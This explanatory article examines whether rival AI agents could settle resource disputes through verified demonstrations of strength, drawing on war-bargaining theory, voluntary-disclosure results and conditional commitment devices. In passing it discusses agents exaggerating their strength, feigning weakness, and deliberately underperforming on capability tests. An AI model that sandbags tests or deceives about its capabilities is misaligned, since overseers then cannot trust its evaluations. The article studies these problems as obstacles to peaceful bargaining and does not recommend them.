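# Settling disputes between AI agents by verified demonstrations of capability instead of conflict

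## What is the proposal, and what problem would it solve?

Settlement by verified capability demonstration is a proposed way for two advanced AI agents to resolve a dispute over resources without fighting. An AI agent here is an AI system that pursues goals by acting on its own. Each agent lets the other check how well it would do in a conflict. They then work out who would probably win, divide the resources accordingly, and keep what a fight would have destroyed. The reasoning comes from political scientists who study war between states and have long asked why governments fight when both sides could do better by bargaining.

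Suppose that two agents act for rival companies and want the same block of computing capacity, worth 100 to each of them in some common unit. Either could try to seize all of it by breaking into the other's systems. A fight would cost each agent 10 in damaged equipment and diverted effort, win or lose, and the winner would keep the whole block. One agent is much the better attacker and would win 80 per cent of the time. Fighting is then worth 70 to the strong agent (80 per cent of 100, less 10) and 10 to the weak one (20 per cent of 100, less 10). If they agree to split the capacity 80 to 20, each ends up 10 better off than it could expect to be after a fight. (These numbers are an illustration, chosen for easy arithmetic.)

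However, both agents have to know about the 80 per cent. A weak agent has good reason to pretend to be strong, so a strong agent cannot establish its strength just by asserting it. In a capability demonstration, one agent uses a test, simulation or proof to let another check what it could do in a conflict. This would supply the missing knowledge.

### The bargaining range

The standard model of the problem comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Whatever the outcome of a war, both sides would have done better to agree to it beforehand without fighting. The problem is to explain what stops them from reaching such an agreement.

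Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize of size 1. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would inflict losses of c<sub>A</sub> on A and c<sub>B</sub> on B. War is worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A, so A prefers any larger share to fighting. War is worth 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B, so B prefers peace as long as A's share is below p + c<sub>B</sub>. Both sides prefer any division between those two limits, called the bargaining range, to war. The width of the range is c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>, so it exists whenever fighting causes any losses.

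In the running example, the range is 20 wide in every pairing, and only its position changes. Two agents of equal strength each win half the time.

| Pairing | Value of fighting to the first agent | Value of fighting to the second agent | First agent's share in a deal that both prefer to fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong against weak | 70 | 10 | between 70 and 90 |
| Strong against strong | 40 | 40 | between 40 and 60 |
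| Weak against weak | 40 | 40 | between 40 and 60 |

A split in proportion to the win probabilities always falls inside the range, and it falls in the middle when the two costs are equal. But nothing in the model favors it over the other splits in the range. If the strong agent can make one final offer that the weak agent must accept or reject, the strong agent does best to demand just under 90, and the weak agent does best to accept. "Divide by strength" is therefore a convention for choosing among many peaceful deals, and a strong agent with a good bargaining position might hold out for more than its proportional share.

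The result rests on three assumptions that Fearon considers mild. First, a true probability of victory must exist, even if neither side knows it. Second, neither side can be so fond of gambling that it prefers a coin flip for everything to a sure half. Third, the prize must be divisible. Where it is not, the sides can often compensate each other with something else or draw lots. Fearon borrows the example of Sicilian Mafia families, who apparently avoided costly internal wars by using a lottery to allocate construction contracts.

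The model also assumes that the parties are rational. Clifton (2020) warns in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, that this assumption may fail for AI systems. A system with humans in the loop, or one produced by an evolution-like training process, may rely on a mix of heuristics that no utility function describes neatly. The model shows what capable and consistent bargainers could gain, but not whether real systems would bargain that way.

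### Why talk is not enough

Even when a bargaining range exists, agents may fail to find it if they disagree about their chances of winning a fight. Suppose two agents have 100 to divide, and each believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Each then refuses anything below 70. Their demands add up to 140, so they would fight, even though both are sincere.

Rational agents should not stay in that position for long. Fearon relies on the game theorist John Harsanyi's principle that two rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should reach the same estimate of its probability. If they disagree about who would win, at least one must have private information, facts about its own strength or costs that the other does not know. Each should also realise that its own estimate is unreliable because it leaves out whatever the other is hiding. If they pooled what they know,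 they would reach a common estimate and see the bargaining range.

But the same facts also determine who gets what, which gives agents a reason to lie about them. Suppose the agents announce their strength and split what is in dispute 80 to 20 in favor of the one that claims to be stronger, or 50 to 50 if the announcements match. A weak agent facing a weak opponent gets 50 by telling the truth and 80 by claiming to be strong. Facing a strong opponent, it gets 20 by telling the truth and 50 by lying. Lying gains it 30 either way, so every agent, weak or strong, claims to be strong, and the announcements carry no information. Fearon proves a version of this for his model, in which one state makes a demand after hearing the other declare what it would fight for. If making the declaration does not itself lower the declaring state's payoff, the demand and the risk of war are the same whatever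 the declaration was, setting aside equilibria in which the first state picks its demand at random.

His historical cases illustrate the mechanism. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia would have said much the same if it were bluffing. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

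The 1904 war between Russia and Japan is closer to the AI case, because the two sides disagreed about their relative strength. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided that Japan attacked at once. The two estimates add up to far more than 100 per cent. The Japanese one rested on better evidence, because Japan had a superior intelligence service and knew what a decade of reform had done for its army. Russia, confident in its position, would not make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Most historians who have studied the case think the Japanese government would have accepted a compromise, so it had a motive to correct the Russian estimate, but it had no good way to do so. Russia had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of its troops, and explaining how Japan planned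 to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

A side in a dispute can persuade its opponent by taking actions so risky or burdensome that a weak or irresolute side would not take them. States mobilise troops, build weapons and sign alliances partly for this reason. But many of the actions that persuade do so because they create a real danger of war. Fearon notes that a rising state may even seek out a war to show that it is stronger than others realise. Fighting demonstrates capability but is ruinously destructive, and the proposal for AI agents amounts to looking for a less destructive way to demonstrate it.

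### When no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace

Perhaps a clever enough negotiation could get by without any demonstration. The agents might use a mediator, or many rounds of offers, or a scheme that rewards honesty. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), settle the question for all such procedures at once. They require only that agreements be voluntary, so that either side can reject a proposed settlement and fight, even after it has seen the terms. Both sides know the costs of war, and each has private information about its own strength. Under those conditions a procedure that always avoids war exists if the combined costs of fighting reach a certain threshold. Below the threshold there is none. The version of Clifton's agenda that the Effective Altruism Foundation published on the forum LessWrong takes this theorem as a starting point for its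 discussion of peaceful bargaining, and gives the reason in one line: a peaceful settlement has to compensate each side's strongest possible type for what that type would expect to gain in a war. ("Type" is the game theorist's word for one of the possible levels of strength that an agent might privately have.)

The threshold in the running example takes four steps to derive. The derivation assumes that each agent is equally likely to be strong or weak, independently of the other, and knows only its own strength.

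1. Any bargaining procedure, however elaborate, has an equivalent in which each agent privately reports its strength to a referee, the referee applies a fixed rule, and honest reporting is each agent's best choice. Economists call this the revelation principle. If no referee's rule can guarantee peace, no procedure can.
2. If the rule never leads to war, an agent's payoff depends only on what it reports, since its true strength matters only in a fight. A weak agent can make the same report as a strong one. Honest reporting therefore requires that strong and weak agents expect the same share.
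3. A strong agent that goes to war faces a weak opponent half the time and wins with probability 0.8, and faces a strong opponent half the time and wins with probability 0.5. On average it wins 65, less its cost of fighting. It will not settle for less than that.
4. So every agent, strong or weak, must expect at least 65 minus its cost. There are two agents and only 100 to share. With equal costs, twice (65 − cost) can be at most 100, and the cost must be at least 15 each.

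If fighting costs each side 10, the strong types would need 55 each, or 110 in total, so no procedure can guarantee peace. Fey and Ramsay state their theorem for a continuous range of strengths, but the reasoning also applies to two levels, and their formula gives the same threshold of 30 in combined costs.

Both agents know that some division would leave them both better off than war, because the bargaining range is 20 wide in every pairing. Even so, they cannot be sure of reaching one, because they do not know which pairing they are in and neither can trust what the other says about it.

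The threshold depends on how much stronger the strong agents are and how rare they are. If a strong agent beats a weak one only 60 per cent of the time, it expects 55 from war before subtracting its losses from fighting. Every agent will then accept an even split without verification if fighting would bring losses of at least 5 each, or 10 in total. If instead only one agent in ten is strong, a strong agent will usually meet a weak one. It expects 77 before losses, so peace is guaranteed without verification only if the losses would be at least 27 each. Verification is therefore most useful when the losses from fighting are small relative to the prize and an agent could be unusually strong without others knowing it.

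War isn't certain just because peace can't be guaranteed, and the example can be used to estimate the losses. Suppose a mediator offers an even split and the agents fight if either refuses. Strong agents refuse and weak ones accept, so war breaks out in three pairings out of four, and the average loss across all pairings is 15 out of 100. A better procedure asks both agents to declare their strength. Two agents who both say "weak" split evenly, a declared strong agent gets 70 against a declared weak one, and two agents who both say "strong" have to fight. A weak agent then expects 40 whether it bluffs or tells the truth, so it has no reason to bluff. War occurs only when two strong agents meet, which is a quarter of the time, and the average loss falls to 5. When two strong agents fight, each already knows that the other is strong, and both would much rather split evenly. But weak agents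 would start bluffing if the procedure allowed that split, so without verification some fighting is needed to keep the declarations honest.

An outside subsidy can replace some of that discipline. Fey and Ramsay show that a third party can make peace possible by adding enough to the prize. In the example it would have to add 10, so that every agent could receive the 55 that a strong one demands. Fey and Ramsay also show that peace is harder to reach when agents' strength is hidden than when only their aversion to fighting is. If both agents know that one would win 80 per cent of the time, an 80 to 20 split is better than war for both, however much each minds fighting. A mediator could propose that split without asking either agent anything, but has no such split to propose when the odds are hidden. A demonstration should therefore prioritise verifying strength, which is presumably much easier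 to test than an agent's willingness to suffer losses.

Verifying strengths solves the problem in the example. Each pairing has its own range, and the agents know which one applies, so they can pick a split inside it: 80 to 20 when a strong agent meets a weak one, and 50 to 50 otherwise. Strong agents get better terms than weak ones without any risk of war. Fey and Ramsay prove that this is impossible while strength stays private, because different types can then expect different payoffs only if war has a positive probability. Compared with the two procedures above, verification saves between 5 and 15 out of 100 in an average encounter. The gain is modest, and a resource-intensive demonstration could offset much of it.

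Verification does not address the other main cause of war in Fearon's account, the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a side cannot bind itself to keep it. Two states can agree about their relative power and still fight if one is growing stronger and cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay that applies Fearon's model to states racing to build artificial superintelligence, argues that commitment problems contribute more than private information to the danger of a pre-emptive war.

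### Where the idea came from

The core of the proposal is already in Fearon's article, which argues that if both sides shared their private information, they would reach a consensus military estimate and see bargains that both prefer to a fight. Fearon was explaining why governments don't do this, and later papers on AI consider whether machines might.

The boldest version of the argument, found in online discussions of AI, is that because war wastes resources, two sufficiently rational agents will agree on its likely outcome and trade resources in that proportion. This assumes that the agents will reach agreement, which is the hard step, because each gains by making the other overestimate its strength. A more capable agent may also be better at deception.

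The best-known illustration of the idea is in Scott Alexander's essay "The Hour I First Believed", which LessWrong's glossary entry *Values handshakes* quotes at length. Humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks, and the two meet in the middle. A war would consume resources, might leave the victor vulnerable to a third party, and might provoke the loser into scorched-earth destruction. Alexander adds that superintelligent predictors might both know in advance who would win, which would make fighting redundant. If they agree that the odds are 60 to 40, they can settle on that basis. In his version, they merge into a single successor that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix, instead of dividing the territory. Alexander assumes they can agree on the odds through predictive power alone. That may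 be too generous, since an agent's prediction is only as good as its information, and its opponent can use its own superintelligent abilities to hide things.

In a 2020 agenda, Clifton combined these strands with the formal work on war by applying Fearon's explanations to AI systems. Clifton suggested that these systems may differ from states in relevant ways, since they may be better able to make credible commitments, modify themselves, and model one another. Clifton also listed obstacles to the approach. Fey and Ramsay's agents share a formula that turns two strengths into a win probability, but real agents might disagree about the formula, and they may hide their costs as well as their strength.

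These ideas are still theoretical. Clifton presents settlement by simulated conflict as a worked example in a list of research directions, and LessWrong calls values handshakes "a proposed form of trade between superintelligences". Neither describes a real dispute that two AI systems settled this way.

### Test, simulation and proof

A capability demonstration could take three forms, which differ mainly in how much an agent has to give away.

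In a test, an agent performs a task while its counterpart watches or scores the result. The two agents in the opening example might each try to break into a copy of a well-defended network, then compare how far they got and how fast. Tests are useful because an agent cannot easily fake success. However, it can fake failure by deliberately underperforming, and a successful attempt may teach the observer how the attack works. The agents also still have to infer from the test results who would win a real fight.

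A simulation estimates the win probability directly, as the share of simulated conflicts that a side wins. In Clifton's example, which draws on work by the political scientist Robert Powell, two countries dispute an indivisible territory. Both trust a war simulator, and they let a single draw from it decide who gets the territory. Each has the same chance of winning as in a real war, but avoids the losses of fighting one. With the running numbers, the strong agent would have an 80 per cent chance of getting the whole 100 and the weak agent a 20 per cent chance, and neither would lose 10 by fighting. Clifton concludes that indivisible stakes are a less plausible reason for war than private information or weak commitments. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that such cases are really commitment problems, because a draw settles the dispute only if the loser accepts the result. To get the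 odds right, the simulator also needs an accurate account of each agent's abilities and plans, which each has reason to distort or withhold.

An agent could use cryptography to prove a fact about its strength without revealing the details. The main tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For instance, an agent might prove that a program it has committed to in advance solves a certain share of a set of attack problems, without disclosing the program or its solutions. The Effective Altruism Foundation's version of the agenda mentions zero-knowledge proofs for related purposes, such as showing that a robot's physical action follows from the source code it has disclosed, but it does not work out a proof of strength.

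Japan's position in 1904 shows roughly how the three methods compare. Tokyo had two problems. Russia would not believe a mere claim, and a convincing explanation would have given away the war plan. A live test of Japanese forces might have overcome Russia's disbelief, but it would have exposed how they fought. A simulator would have needed the plan as an input, so its usefulness would have depended on who ran it and what leaked. Only a proof could, in principle, solve both problems, but someone would first have to reduce "we would probably win" to a statement precise enough to prove.

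## Would an agent that can prove its strength choose to do so?

Suppose engineers have solved that problem, so that an agent can prove its strength with evidence its rival can check and nobody can fake. Economists call this verifiable disclosure. A weak agent can then no longer pretend to be strong, which is what made communication fail in Fearon's model. But any agent can still refuse to show anything, and the proposal needs strong agents to disclose their strength.

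### How silence gives an agent away

The best-known argument that an agent would choose to prove its strength comes from separate 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) sets out their shared assumptions. The informed side can withhold information but can reveal only what is true, and it cannot commit in advance to a disclosure policy. The other side draws conclusions from what it sees and what it doesn't see.

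Adding a third level of strength to the running example shows the reasoning. An agent is bargaining with a rival whose strength everyone knows to be medium. The agent is equally likely to be strong, medium or weak, and would win a fight 80, 50 or 20 per cent of the time respectively. The prize is still 100, a fight still costs each side 10, and a demonstration is free. The two sides divide the prize according to the rival's best estimate of the agent's chances of winning.

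1. Suppose that no agent proves anything. The rival's best estimate is the average of the three levels, so every agent gets 50. A strong agent could get 80 by proving its strength, so it does.
2. The rival now knows that a silent agent is not strong. The average of the other two levels is 35, so a silent agent gets 35. A medium agent could get 50 with proof, so it comes forward too.
3. Only weak agents are still silent, and the rival gives a silent agent 20. A weak agent would get the same 20 with proof, so it has nothing left to hide.

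Game theorists call this process unraveling. The rival ends up knowing every agent's strength, even though disclosure is voluntary. Each of the three splits leaves both sides 10 better off than a fight would.

The argument holds only if, in every group of silent agents, at least one would do strictly better by proving its strength than by staying silent, and the rival interprets silence correctly. Either condition can fail in real disputes.

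### Costs, missing proof and final offers

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, credit Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Ronald Dye (1985), among others, with two of the standard exceptions. Jovanovic's exception is that disclosure may be costly. In the example, a strong agent fights if a demonstration would use up more than 10, because it would then end up with less than the 70 it could expect from fighting. The same limit applies to a medium agent. An agent therefore has to lose less by demonstrating its strength than it would itself lose in the war the demonstration replaces.

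A smaller loss from demonstrating strength can stop the unraveling without causing a war. Suppose that a weak agent would win 40 per cent of the time instead of 20, and that a demonstration reduces an agent's payoff by 6. Strong agents still prove their strength. A medium agent stays silent because it would get 44 by proving its strength but gets 45 based on the rival's estimate for the silent group. The weak agent also gets 45, which is 5 more than its strength would earn, and nobody fights.

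Dye's exception arises when the other side doesn't know whether proof is possible. If demonstrations are free in the original three-level example, but half the agents at every level have no means of running one, the silent group contains half the strong agents, half the medium ones and all the weak ones. Their average chance of winning is 42.5 per cent. Weak agents benefit because the rival cannot tell them from strong agents without proof. But a strong agent without proof would get only 42.5 from a settlement and 70 from a fight, so it fights. Ali and colleagues mention a third exception, a naive counterpart that draws no conclusion from silence. If the rival went on giving 50 to every silent agent, weak agents would gladly accept it.

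Their own paper is about an obstacle that has more to do with bargaining power. In their main example, a buyer can prove to a seller how much she values a good, and the seller then names a price that she can accept or reject. If she reveals her exact valuation, the seller charges that amount and she gains nothing from the purchase, so she has no reason to reveal it.

A dispute under threat of war has the same feature if the uninformed side makes the final offer. If a weak agent knows its opponent is strong, its best offer is 70, which is what the strong agent would get by fighting. The strong agent then does no better by proving its strength than by fighting. It would get 10 more than by fighting if they split proportionally, and almost 20 more if it made the final offer itself.

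Ali and colleagues prove that when full revelation never strictly benefits the informed side, and two more technical conditions hold, voluntary disclosure can lead to almost any outcome from full revelation to complete silence. Suppose an outsider knows the informed side's secret and commits to a scheme for releasing information about it. For any such scheme, the disclosure game has an equilibrium with average payoffs arbitrarily close to those the scheme would produce. They apply the theorem to pricing, policy negotiations and insurance, so it bears on war only by analogy, but the same mechanism applies.

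Suppose the medium rival makes the final offer to a silent agent that is strong with probability two-thirds and medium with probability one-third. An offer of 70 guarantees peace and leaves the rival 30. An offer of 40 would satisfy only a medium agent and would leave the rival about 27 on average, so the rival offers 70. A strong agent gets 70 with or without proof, and a medium one gets 30 more than if it revealed its strength, so neither has any reason to disclose. If the rival put the chance of facing a strong agent below 60 per cent, it would risk the lower offer, and strong agents would fight.

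### A hidden weak point

Proof can also reveal something the other side can use. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with a story about two countries, which they adapted from earlier work on war by Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar.

Country 1 offers a division of some territory, and country 2 accepts or goes to war. Everyone knows how strong country 1 is, but only country 2 knows whether its own army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and country 1 thinks each equally likely. Whether or not there is a war, country 1 can make a sneak attack on one of the two places. If it guesses correctly, it gains something and hurts country 2. But it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a correct one, so at even odds it doesn't attack.

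Country 2 could prove its strength by letting in inspectors, but they would also find its army's weak point, and country 1 would then know where to strike. If country 1 initially thinks a strong opponent is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer, and a strong country 2 refuses inspection, rejects the offer and fights. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that war can result even when both countries can disclose everything they know.

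Even a small harm from proving its strength can make a strong agent prefer war. In the running example, a strong agent facing a weak one gets 80 by proving its strength, if they split the prize in proportion, and 70 by fighting. It prefers war if the proof exposes it to an attack that reduces its payoff by more than 10. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's story, country 1 makes the final offer, so a strong country 2 that proved its strength would get only what it could expect from war. Any loss from exposure is then enough to make country 2 keep the inspectors out.

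The harm would disappear if inspectors could learn the army's strength without learning its location. DiGiovanni and Clifton instead propose letting country 2 make its disclosure depend on what country 1 has committed to do.

### Secret weapons and surprise

Some strengths last only while the other side doesn't know about them. Suppose an agent wins 80 per cent of the time because it has found an unpatched flaw in its rival's software, and would win only half the time without it. If it demonstrates the attack, the rival can patch the flaw. The two are then evenly matched, and the agent can expect only an even split, which is less than it would have got by attacking. The agent loses its advantage by proving it, even though the demonstration required no resources and exposed no weakness in the agent itself.

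*Conditional Recall* (2025) similarly argues that generals would not reveal secret weapons or plans for a surprise attack, because the other side could walk away from the negotiation and use what it learned in the fight. If both sides hold back for this reason, they cannot base a settlement on their true strengths.

Governments do sometimes reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019/20), study long peacetime rivalries, in which a state can show a secret capability for political advantage or hide it to keep it useful in war. They find that states are more likely to show a capability when it can be duplicated and when it is doubtful that the adversary could counter it. By that reasoning, an agent that knows of a dozen similar flaws could show one without losing its advantage, especially if the rival would struggle to find the rest. If the agent's whole advantage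 were a single flaw that the rival could patch within the hour, showing it would give that advantage away.

A peacetime rivalry lasts for years, though, which gives a state time to benefit from revealing a capability. A dispute between two agents on the verge of fighting is more like a crisis. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jensen identifies three reasons a state might reveal a secret capability in a crisis: to substitute for military action, to reduce the risk in brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

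A strong agent might also go further than hiding one weapon and pretend to be weak altogether. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, starts from a puzzle about the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950 China wanted to keep American forces from advancing through North Korea. A visible mobilisation might have deterred them, but China moved more than 300,000 troops into the country in secret, under orders to freeze whenever aircraft appeared. In late November American commanders still put the Chinese force at about 70,000 at most, against more than 440,000 United Nations troops. They launched an offensive, and the hidden army shattered it. China gained a surprise but lost its chance to deter. (Historians disagree about the motive, and some think that China wanted the fight.)

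In Slantchev's model, player 1 is privately either strong or weak and demands a share of the prize. If player 2 rejects the demand, they fight, but player 2 can first spend resources on arming, which is worthwhile only against a strong opponent. A strong player 1 therefore gets a better deal if player 2 believes it is strong, but does better in a war if player 2 believes it is weak. Slantchev shows that under certain conditions there are equilibria in which a strong player 1 sometimes makes a large demand, which reveals its strength, and sometimes copies the modest demand of a weak player. Player 2 rejects the modest demand less often than the large one, and doesn't arm when it does.

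Perhaps counterintuitively, feints are less common in the model when surprise is worth more. If an unprepared war against a strong opponent would go very badly, player 2 arms as a precaution even when it thinks such an opponent is unlikely. Player 1 then has to make an even smaller demand to avoid alarming player 2, which makes the feint less attractive.

Slantchev's players can communicate only through the size of their demands, but an agent that could prove its strength would face the same temptation to hide it. Suppose that the prize is worth 100, that a strong agent loses 10 by fighting, and that it would win 80 per cent of the time against an unprepared rival and 60 per cent against a prepared one. A surprise attack is then worth 70. If the agent proves its strength first, it gets 80 if the talks succeed and 50 if they fail, so proof is the better choice only if the talks have more than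 a two-in-three chance of success. An agent that distrusts the negotiation therefore has reason to keep quiet, and its rival can no longer be sure that silence means weakness, which is the inference that unraveling depends on.

AI systems have a related option in tests, where a system might deliberately perform below its ability.

### Inspections that reveal targets

The best historical evidence on these problems comes from arms control, where states have often had to decide how much to let their rivals see. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that something must make inspection itself unattractive, because states seldom agree to limit their weapons even when an agreement would save both sides money. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is not enough, they argue, because a state could always dispel its rival's fear by letting in enough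 inspectors.

Their model has two states bargaining over many rounds. State B can secretly invest in arms, which succeeds with some probability in each round. State A can make an offer or take a costly action such as attacking or building arms of its own. B also chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, which makes its cheating easier to detect but may improve A's prospects in a war. An agreement must meet two requirements:

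- Monitoring must be good enough to deter B from cheating. This sets a minimum level of openness, which rises with B's temptation to cheat.
- Monitoring must not reveal so much that A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. This sets a maximum.

If A can see enough from outside, through satellites or spies, B doesn't have to open itself to monitoring. Otherwise, an agreement is possible only when the least transparency A needs to detect cheating is below the most B can safely allow. If monitoring gave A no military advantage, B could safely allow any amount, and the two states could always reach an agreement, however strong B's temptation to cheat.

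Coe and Vaynman test the model against records of several negotiations. In the 1920s the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count while they were under construction. They never limited armies or air forces, because that would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and its safety depended on other countries not knowing. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain was in the position of the weak agent in the unraveling argument, so its resistance to inspection should have revealed its weakness. Perhaps the reason it did not is that a well-armed country would also have had secrets to protect from inspectors.

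By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programs to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and it could have gained a great deal by proving this. But to prove it, Iraq would have had to let inspectors into Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both concealed the weapons programs and guarded him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, senior American officials took this as evidence that it had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. The officials reasoned much like the rival in the unraveling argument, and they were wrong because they missed Iraq's other reason for withholding proof, which was to protect Saddam.

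The Soviet Union and the United States overcame this obstacle when they negotiated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. In the second round of talks they proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was a banned type but revealed no technical details of other missiles. Soviet leaders had decided that their generals were exaggerating the danger of inspections.

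The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off appeared in these rivalries, but it may have caused a much smaller share of that spending. Coe and Vaynman also chose their cases for variety, so the cases cannot show how often the trade-off decides the outcome. The inspectors were checking compliance with a limit, which is usually a narrower question than who would win a war. An inspection of overall strength would probably have to reveal more.

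### When the ability to prove strength does harm

Being able to prove its strength can leave an agent worse off, whereas in the cases so far the agent could at worst decline to do so. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an attacker faces a defender that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker can launch a major attack, a minor attack or none, and the payoffs depend on this choice and on the defender's strength.

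| Attacker's choice | Payoffs if the defender is strong | Payoffs if the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | defender 0, attacker −2 | defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Minor attack | defender 2, attacker 1 | defender 2, attacker 2 |
| No attack | defender 3, attacker 2 | defender 3, attacker 0 |

If nobody can prove which type the defender is, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none. So it launches a minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether it is strong or weak.

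Adding an AI system that knows the defender's type, wants to help it and can publicly prove what it knows lowers the defender's average payoff from 2 to −3.5. When the defender is strong, the AI proves it, the attacker stays away, and the defender gets 3. When the AI is silent, the attacker concludes that the defender is weak, because the AI would have proved its strength if it could. The attacker then launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. Mattsson and colleagues note that the AI could prevent the loss by committing in advance to reveal nothing. Without that commitment, the AI would not stay silent, because whenever the defender is strong, it does better by proving it.

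The example shows only that such games exist, and the size of the loss depends on the payoffs its inventors chose. The effect is milder in the running example, where both agents may be strong or weak. Under the earlier procedure without verification, in which agents declared their strength and two strong ones had to fight, a weak agent could expect 40 and a strong agent 55. If both agents' strength is verified and they split the prize in proportion, a weak agent can expect 35 and a strong one 65. Verification therefore lowers what a weak agent can expect by 5 and raises what a strong agent can expect by 10, so an agent that did not yet know its own strength would welcome it. The effect is milder because an agent whose rival knows it is weak still gets a settlement better than war, whereas Mattsson and colleagues' defender suffers a devastating attack in that situation.

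The same worry has shaped health insurance law. Someone who can show an insurer a favorable genetic test may get a better contract, but the insurer may then suspect that anyone who doesn't show one is a higher risk. Ali and colleagues find that having this option could leave people seeking insurance better or worse off, depending on which equilibrium emerges. In 2008 the United States Congress barred health insurers from basing their contracts on genetic test results, out of concern that people would in effect have to disclose them.

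## Can an agent reveal its strength only to a counterpart that is bound to settle?

An agent that demonstrates an attack on an unpatched flaw loses its advantage because the rival can leave the talks, repair the flaw and then fight. If the rival had bound itself to a settlement before it saw the attack, it would have learned about the flaw too late to use the knowledge. Conditional disclosure means revealing private information only if the other side is bound to a stated agreement.

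*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) gives an example of how this could work. An agent discloses its chance of winning and the technology behind it, on condition that its rival accepts a lottery with the same odds but none of the losses of conflict, and does not use the technology against the agent. If the agent would win 80 per cent of the time against an unsuspecting rival, the lottery is worth 80 to the agent and 20 to the rival.

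The rival has to sign before it knows the odds. It can do so safely because a lottery with the same odds as the war is worth 10 more to it than the war, whatever the odds turn out to be. But the rival needs to be sure that the odds it later sees are the true ones, and the agent needs to be sure that the rival cannot back out after seeing the technology or after losing the lottery.

### Types and devices

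DiGiovanni and Clifton built a general model of such arrangements. It starts from an ordinary conflict or negotiation, called the base game, in which each agent has a type that only it knows. A type can include anything relevant to the outcome, such as the agent's strength, the flaws it has found in its rival's software and the weak points in its own. The agents share a prior, meaning they agree on how likely each combination of types was before anyone learned their own.

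Each agent chooses a commitment device, a binding rule that acts on its behalf. The device contains two functions. The disclosure function reads the other agents' devices and returns, for each of those agents, 1 to reveal its own agent's type or 0 to reveal nothing. The response function reads the same devices and a random signal that everyone can see, then picks an action. The signal lets the agents hold a lottery. A device can withhold its agent's type but cannot misreport it.

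The game then runs as follows:

1. Chance draws the types, and each agent learns its own.
2. The agents choose their devices simultaneously.
3. Each device reads the others and reveals its owner's type or withholds it.
4. The random signal arrives, and each device acts on the signal and on whatever the others have revealed.

Rules that depend on each other can be circular. If each device reveals only when the other would reveal, neither decision can be made before the other. The model avoids this by treating devices as labelled objects, so a device can check which device the other agent has chosen without having to predict what that device will do.

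### The folk theorem

A folk theorem describes all the payoffs that rational agents can get in equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, a set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. For two agents, let x<sub>j</sub>(t<sub>j</sub>) be agent j's expected payoff when its type is t<sub>j</sub>, let u<sub>j</sub> be its payoff in the base game when the types are t, and let E be the average over the other agent's possible types.

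- **Feasibility.** Some joint plan μ, which can depend on both types, produces the payoffs: x<sub>j</sub>(t<sub>j</sub>) = E[u<sub>j</sub>(t, μ)].
- **Individual rationality.** The other agent has a punishment τ, which can depend on its own type, such that x<sub>j</sub>(t<sub>j</sub>) ≥ max E[u<sub>j</sub>(t, a<sub>j</sub>, τ)] for every type t<sub>j</sub>, where the maximum is over j's possible actions a<sub>j</sub>. In words, whatever its type, j expects at least as much from the plan as from making the best of the punishment.

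To reach such payoffs, both agents choose the same device. Each device checks whether the other agent's device matches it. If so, it reveals its owner's type and carries out its part of μ. Otherwise it reveals nothing and carries out the punishment τ. An agent that chooses any other device is therefore punished, and does no better because the original payoffs are individually rational. Conversely, no equilibrium can give an agent less than it could secure under punishment, because the agent would switch to a device that took its best action.

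In the running example, a strong agent expects 65 from a proportional split and a weak one expects 35. The punishment is a fight, which leaves them with 55 and 25. The proportional split therefore meets both conditions, and peace is an equilibrium. But Fey and Ramsay's theorem shows that when fighting destroys this much value and strength stays private, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace.

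Françoise Forges proved a similar folk theorem in 2013 for agents that can bind themselves but cannot verify each other's types. Her theorem has an extra condition, incentive compatibility, which requires that no type gain from the plan treating it as a different type. The proportional split violates this condition, since a weak agent that passed for strong would expect 65 instead of 35. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop the condition because their plan uses types that the devices have verified. A weak agent would still like to pass for strong, but its device can only reveal that it is weak or reveal nothing, and revealing nothing brings punishment.

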